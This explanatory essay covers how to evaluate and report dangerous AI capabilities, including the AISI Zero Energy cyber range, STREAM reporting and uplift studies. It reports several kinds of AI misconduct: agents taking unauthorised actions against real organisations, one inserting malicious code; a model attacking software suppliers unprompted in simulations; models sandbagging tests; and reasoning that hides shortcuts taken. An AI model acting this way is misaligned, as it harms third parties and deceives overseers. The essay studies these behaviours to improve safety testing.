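Costs can be confusing even in a careful report. ARC Prize calculates them from public prices, so outsiders can check them. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra result in the table above cost more than that, and the policy doesn't make clear how such results fit the limit.

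Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified is a good example of most of the template, and it includes the reasons for the settings. Epoch AI instructs models not to change the tests because the benchmark grades with the original ones, so a model that renamed something and updated the tests to match would fail. Models can use up to 2 million new tokens, plus 20 million that the provider has stored from earlier turns. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. It also cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history.

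The page also lists every change to the evaluation, with a version number and a note on whether Epoch AI expects the change to affect scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environment and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It named the new version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Without these steps, readers could easily have mistaken the higher scores for progress in the models.

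Even a complete report can't guarantee that others will get the same result. Biderman and colleagues describe how Meta's Llama developers had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report because PaLM wasn't public. A company can also withdraw a model that outsiders once used. The logs are then the only way to check the old score, and they also allow the answers to be regraded if the answer key turns out to be wrong.

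## Applying the guidelines to safety evaluation

In dangerous-capability evaluations, missing a capability usually does far more harm than raising a false alarm. If a test understates how well a model breaks into computer networks, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. The same error in an accounting benchmark may just lead a company to buy a slightly worse program.

Suppose it costs 20 times as much. If *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, the developer should add safeguards whenever

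20 × *p* > 1 − *p*

This holds for any *p* above 1/21, or about 5%. A test that leaves a 10% chance that the model is dangerous is therefore not good enough, though most software buyers would accept those odds. The figure of 20 is invented, and false alarms also do harm, since unnecessary safeguards can block legitimate security or medical research. But whenever a miss is much worse than a false alarm, evaluators need to estimate the most a model could do rather than how it typically performs.

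### Benchmarks in developers' risk frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a risk framework naming capabilities that would be too dangerous without strong safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of AI developers), describes three ways to find out whether a model has reached one of these capabilities.

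| Assessment | What evaluators do | What would suggest low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the new model with an older one, mostly on benchmarks | It scores below a model that the developer already considers safe |
| Bottleneck | Test a skill whose absence, according to experts, now holds attackers back | A novice using the model performs well below expert level |
| Threat simulation | Run a safe imitation of much of an attack, often with human participants | The model adds little to what people can do without it |

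Benchmarks are mostly a first filter. Automated comparisons take days and are often enough for a model well behind the leaders. If they can't settle the question, the developer moves on to the other two, which take longer and need outside experts. The Forum says developers may err towards testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

The filter fails if the benchmark can't detect an improvement. OpenAI's report on its model o3 listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier version, where the model picks a single correct option. When the test's makers later required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.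 Anyone who relied on the first comparison would have seen no increase in risk.

### When a low score is evidence of safety

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. AISI's hacking tests with small token budgets, for example, badly underestimated what the leading models could do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives an invented example of a low score that would be reassuring. People with undergraduate training in science average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the evaluators register that score as the threshold before testing the model. They consider the test much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% probably can't give expert-level help. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, and calls for more tests. On a very hard test, by contrast,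 a pass is strong evidence of danger, and a failure is only weak evidence of safety.

Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A model that gets 55 of 100 questions right scores below a 60% threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so its true score could be above 60%.

To support the claim that a model can't do something, evaluators need most of the following:

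- **An easier task that the harmful one requires.** If the model fails at a necessary step, it probably can't do the whole job.
- **A test that works.** Someone else should be able to pass it with the same tools. The logs should show that the model failed for lack of ability, and not because it refused or a program crashed.
- **Elicitation at least as strong as an attacker's.** The Forum suggests keeping a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions for this purpose, possibly with extra training on the capability in question.
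- **Scores that have levelled off.** If the model was still improving when its budget ran out, its limit is unknown.
- **Enough data.** The whole confidence interval should lie below the threshold.
- **A margin and an expiry date.** People keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, so it may be able to do more in six months than on the day of the test.

Even then, the claim covers only the methods the evaluators tried. The Forum warns that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck. An attacker might also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

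### Which recommendations carry over

About half of the general advice on benchmarks needs no change for safety evaluations.

| Recommendation | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Unchanged, but name the attacker and the harm as well |
| Check the items and graders | Unchanged |
| Report the uncertainty | Unchanged; the upper end of the interval matters most |
| Keep and read the logs | Unchanged; low scores need the closest reading |
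| Keep a held-out set | Unchanged |
| Publish items | Changed: publish a redacted example and show the rest to an outside party |
| Report the average score | Changed: also report how many tasks the model solved at least once |
| Use standard settings | Changed: elicit each model as well as a plausible attacker could |
| Test the product as customers get it | Changed: test ability with safeguards off, then test the safeguards |
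| Restrict internet access | Changed: protect outsiders from the model as well as the answers |

"Biology knowledge" is too vague a construct for a safety evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues give a more specific example, in which a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make a particular class of dangerous pathogen. Readers can then judge whether a question about laboratory technique is relevant to the difficulties that group would face.

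Graders need the same checks in safety evaluations, but rejecting correct answers is now a worse error than accepting wrong ones. It can make a dangerous model look safe, and few people investigate reassuring results. Accepting wrong answers causes a false alarm, which somebody will probably investigate. Audits of SWE-bench and its successors found many errors of both kinds.

Even when the aim is an upper estimate of a model's capability, it is better to tune prompts on some items, test on others and use the top of the resulting confidence interval. Without a held-out set, choosing the highest-scoring of ten prompts also raises the estimate, but the increase due to luck is the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so it does not help distinguish them.

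An average success rate can understate risk because attackers can often try again. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that attackers lose little by failing and that nobody notices the failures. For an attack that alerts the victim on the first try, the 5% single-attempt rate is more relevant.

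Evaluators switch safeguards off because determined attackers may get around them, or steal the model and remove them. If evaluators tested a model only with its safeguards on, they couldn't separate what it can do from how well its developer restrains it. The developer needs to know both, so it should also run a second test in which the safeguards are on and people try to get past them.

Allowing AI agents internet access during evaluations has become riskier. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 AISI test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the providers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, as was common practice.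 A simulated internet gives evaluators much of the realism without putting real people and organisations at risk.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). An earlier range was small and weakly defended, and had a planted way in. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way through such a network by themselves, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

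The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Each model began on a separate machine that could reach the network, but it had no login. It had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator of the research systems, and it got no other instructions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

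| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the headline comes from a single run by GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours is a better guide to how long the model usually takes.

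The models succeeded in all 12 runs on the Zero Energy network, which gives a 95% interval of 76–100% for their chance of success. That interval applies only to further attempts at this network. Because Zero Energy is a single test item, we can't use repeated runs on it to estimate how often the models would get through other networks.

The test also shows how much the token budget matters. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, its budget for hacking tests in March, at least half of these successes would have been failures, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the limit. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra might well have looked as harmless as GPT-5.6 Sol.

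AISI disclosed a long list of conditions, and each affects a different part of the conclusion.

| Disclosure | What it does to the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | The result is about what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts | It doesn't show that the models could get through while defenders were trying to stop them |
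| A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | It doesn't show that they could have got in from outside |
| One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation | A real network with those protections might be harder to break into |
| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | The result doesn't cover fully updated systems |
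| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems | Real networks could be harder or easier |
| Recovering one password was the whole goal | It doesn't show that the models could steal data or cause damage afterwards |
| Better software, more money or human guidance could improve the results | The models' real limit may be higher |

The router error is the most serious of these because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to include. AISI could measure its effect by fixing the router and rerunning the test. The error matters less for the comparison between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same network, it had the same extra access and still failed.

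Because the test has no defenders, it may make attacks look easier than they would be in practice. A median run of more than 15 hours would give a security team time to notice something, but the test doesn't show whether the team would. The lack of users and old systems has the opposite effect and makes the test harder, since real attackers often get in by tricking an employee or finding a forgotten machine.

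Readers can't combine these effects into a corrected score, but they can use them to narrow the claim. The test is strong evidence that both Astra models can find their own way through a fairly well-defended network once they can reach its internal services. It is much weaker evidence that they could break into a typical company unnoticed. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. That rating leads to stricter safeguards, so OpenAI has good reason to act on the narrower claim without waiting for proof of the broader one.

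### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models, also contains rules on evaluation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains one way to comply with the Act, but developers may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

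Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to have three qualities familiar from experimental science. Zero Energy shows what each one means in practice.

**Internal validity** means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. The router error threatens internal validity because it may account for some of the success.

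**External validity** is weaker because the network had no defenders or cloud services.

To **reproduce** the evaluation, others would need the exact model, the network's configuration, the scaffold, the token limit and the grading rule. For a dangerous test, perhaps only another government institute should have all of these.

An evaluation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, anyone who rebuilt Zero Energy with the same router error would probably get the same flawed result.

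Signatories must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the elicitation has to keep the risks of under-elicitation and deception by the model low, and match the expected use and the abilities of likely attackers. A quick run with default settings would not meet this requirement, but the requirement doesn't specify how much effort is enough, and the answer will change as methods improve.

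The Code doesn't explain every practical step. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers some of the missing steps, with practices for the same three qualities, from designing an evaluation to documenting it.

### What developers report

Readers of a safety report can't check any of this unless the developer describes the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

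- the threat that the test is about, and which results would rule a capability in or out
- how people wrote and graded the items
- the model version, active safeguards and elicitation
- scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions
- a human baseline or another comparison
- the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

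STREAM gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns nothing. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a bad evaluation, though readers would then be able to see its flaws.

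Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts graded independently before all three authors settled the grades, and the companies could object. They counted 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives. Across the three reports, 16 of these were met at least partly by at least one evaluation, and eight were met fully. Individual evaluations met fewer, as none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria even partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

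No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong. These omissions are serious because readers need this information to judge whether a low score means anything.

Missing comparisons can also hide a worrying result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison overstates the model's relative performance.

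The study is limited because McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM, the three reports predate the standard, and the companies were already among the most open about these tests. Reporting may have improved since, but in spring 2025 even good reports left out much of what an outsider would need.

### Refusals, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

A refusal usually counts as a failure, so safety training can make a capable model look incapable. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. That is good news about the safeguards, but it would badly distort a capability score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated attacks. If the models refused as often in that test as in OpenAI's, and those rates applied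 to the remaining tasks, they would score

0.59 × 0.085 ≈ 5% and 0.27 × 0.41 ≈ 11%

The more capable model would appear safer, so evaluators should count refusals separately and, where they can, use a version of the model that rarely refuses.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test may act more cautiously than it would elsewhere, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make a low score misleading, but recognising a test can't explain a high score, because it doesn't give a model skills it lacks. Evaluation awareness could therefore explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, but not the Astra models' success.

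The Frontier Model Forum wrote that models showed only a basic ability to manipulate results, and only when told to. It did not yet consider spontaneous sandbagging a significant risk. But its guidance cites developers' reports from early 2025, so that judgement is too old to rely on for models from late 2026.

Some developers had already begun comparing a model's answers with one another and analysing its written reasoning. These methods can catch underperformance but can't rule it out. In AISI's July 2026 study of cheating, models' written reasoning often left out the shortcut they had taken, so reasoning that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice one. Counting how often models mention being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often they recognise it.

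Unexpected patterns are more useful. If a model fails easy items but solves hard ones, or does far worse on hacking tasks than its general programming skill suggests, evaluators should look for an explanation before they accept the score. The Forum says an unexpectedly low result may mean that the set-up is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can also train the model on a few examples. If its score then rises by more than those examples could plausibly explain, the model probably already had the ability.

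### What a model can do and what it tends to do

One success is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, but to show that it tends to, evaluators have to estimate how often it does so in the situations that arise in real use.

Testing a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities reverses several choices. Strong elicitation is right for a capability test, but it spoils a test of tendencies, because prompting a model towards an action can't show how often it would take that action unprompted. Safeguards should be on if the question is about the public product. The items have to be a fair sample of real situations, whereas a capability test can consist entirely of extreme ones. Evaluation awareness is also a bigger problem, since the model may behave well because it recognises the test, and stronger elicitation won't fix that.

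AISI has measured both GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out attacks and its tendency to do so without permission. Zero Energy tested only the ability, because the model had been told to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations the same model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

In the July incident, AISI accidentally found evidence about models' tendencies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports 19 unauthorised actions, of which 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows that models can take such actions without being asked. The rate of 10 in 122 runs applies only to hacking tests with open internet access, so it is weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in everyday tasks such as helping with taxes.

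Ruling out rare behaviour takes many tests. After *n* independent tests without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Three thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.1%. If people give the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate could mean 1,000 incidents daily.

Evaluators should also be wary of broad labels for tendencies, such as "unsafe behaviour". Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently, so a good score on one doesn't mean the model will do well on another.

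### Secret items and outside checks

Some test items are dangerous to publish. A detailed question about modifying a pathogen, with a reference answer, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Publishing it could also put it in the training data of future models. But outsiders found many of the faults in coding benchmarks by reading the tasks and running the graders, which they can't do with a secret test, and there is no reason to expect fewer faults in a secret biology test.

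In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues note that readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. The set is also so small that a score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±17 points.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish an example with the dangerous words blacked out and say whether it is typical in difficulty. The developers also give the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the report what it has seen. This is sensible if the outside party has the time and skill to look for mistakes, but a statement that it merely received the file would be worth very little.

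Evaluators should also withhold only the information that would be dangerous to publish. The number of items, their format, the grading method, the human baseline and the answer key's error rate would rarely help anyone build a weapon, and they are much of what a reader needs to interpret the results.

Outside evaluators need access to the model as well as to the test items. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they often have limited access, information and time, and argues that they would miss fewer capabilities if they had more access. The EU Code requires some of this access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with access that includes the model's written reasoning and a version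 with the fewest safeguards. A developer may skip this step if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exception could become a loophole, because there are few qualified evaluators and developers have tight release schedules.

### Whether benchmarks are too far from real harm

Some critics think benchmarks are too weak as evidence of real harm to guide decisions about danger. Even if a model can answer every question about laboratory work, its user may still fail to carry out that work. The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this, noting that benchmarks test isolated tasks and ignore obstacles such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute also says that capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model searches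 for hidden text, are unrealistic, not complex enough, and poor at representing defenders who watch the network.

One reply is to test in layers, from small skills to whole attacks. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra this way:

| Layer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Small, well-defined tasks | – | 20 of 22 solved at least once |
| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware, easy | 14% | 63% |
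| Real software and hardware, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real software and hardware, elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement shows up in simulated attacks and on real systems as well as on puzzles. The easiest layer would be misleading by itself, since a model that can solve 20 of 22 small tasks still fails most of the medium and hard ones. The difficulty labels are imperfect, because GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. The zeros in the last row don't show that the model could never solve an elite challenge, because low scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

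Layers work less well in biology, where evaluators can't let a model or a person carry out the real attack. They can instead run an uplift study. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one access to the model, limit the other to ordinary sources such as web searches, and compare their success on a harmless imitation of the task. Because the participants have to do the work themselves, the study captures practical mistakes such as dropping a flask.

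Small uplift studies can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 3 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −10 to 40 points, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift". Detecting a difference between 15% and 30% with 80% power takes almost 120 people per group.

Uplift studies also differ from real attacks. Participants get a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers have to find for themselves, so a study can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because volunteers take part for only a few days and a determined attacker may work for months. The Forum considers such studies too expensive to run for every model, and suggests running them occasionally to find out how benchmark scores relate to what people achieve.

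Benchmarks seem best used together with uplift studies or realistic cyber ranges. A benchmark is cheap enough to run on every new model and can show when something has changed, but its makers can only guess which score should cause alarm. An uplift study or cyber range can replace some of that guesswork with evidence, as long as the models and tools haven't changed too much since the researchers ran it.
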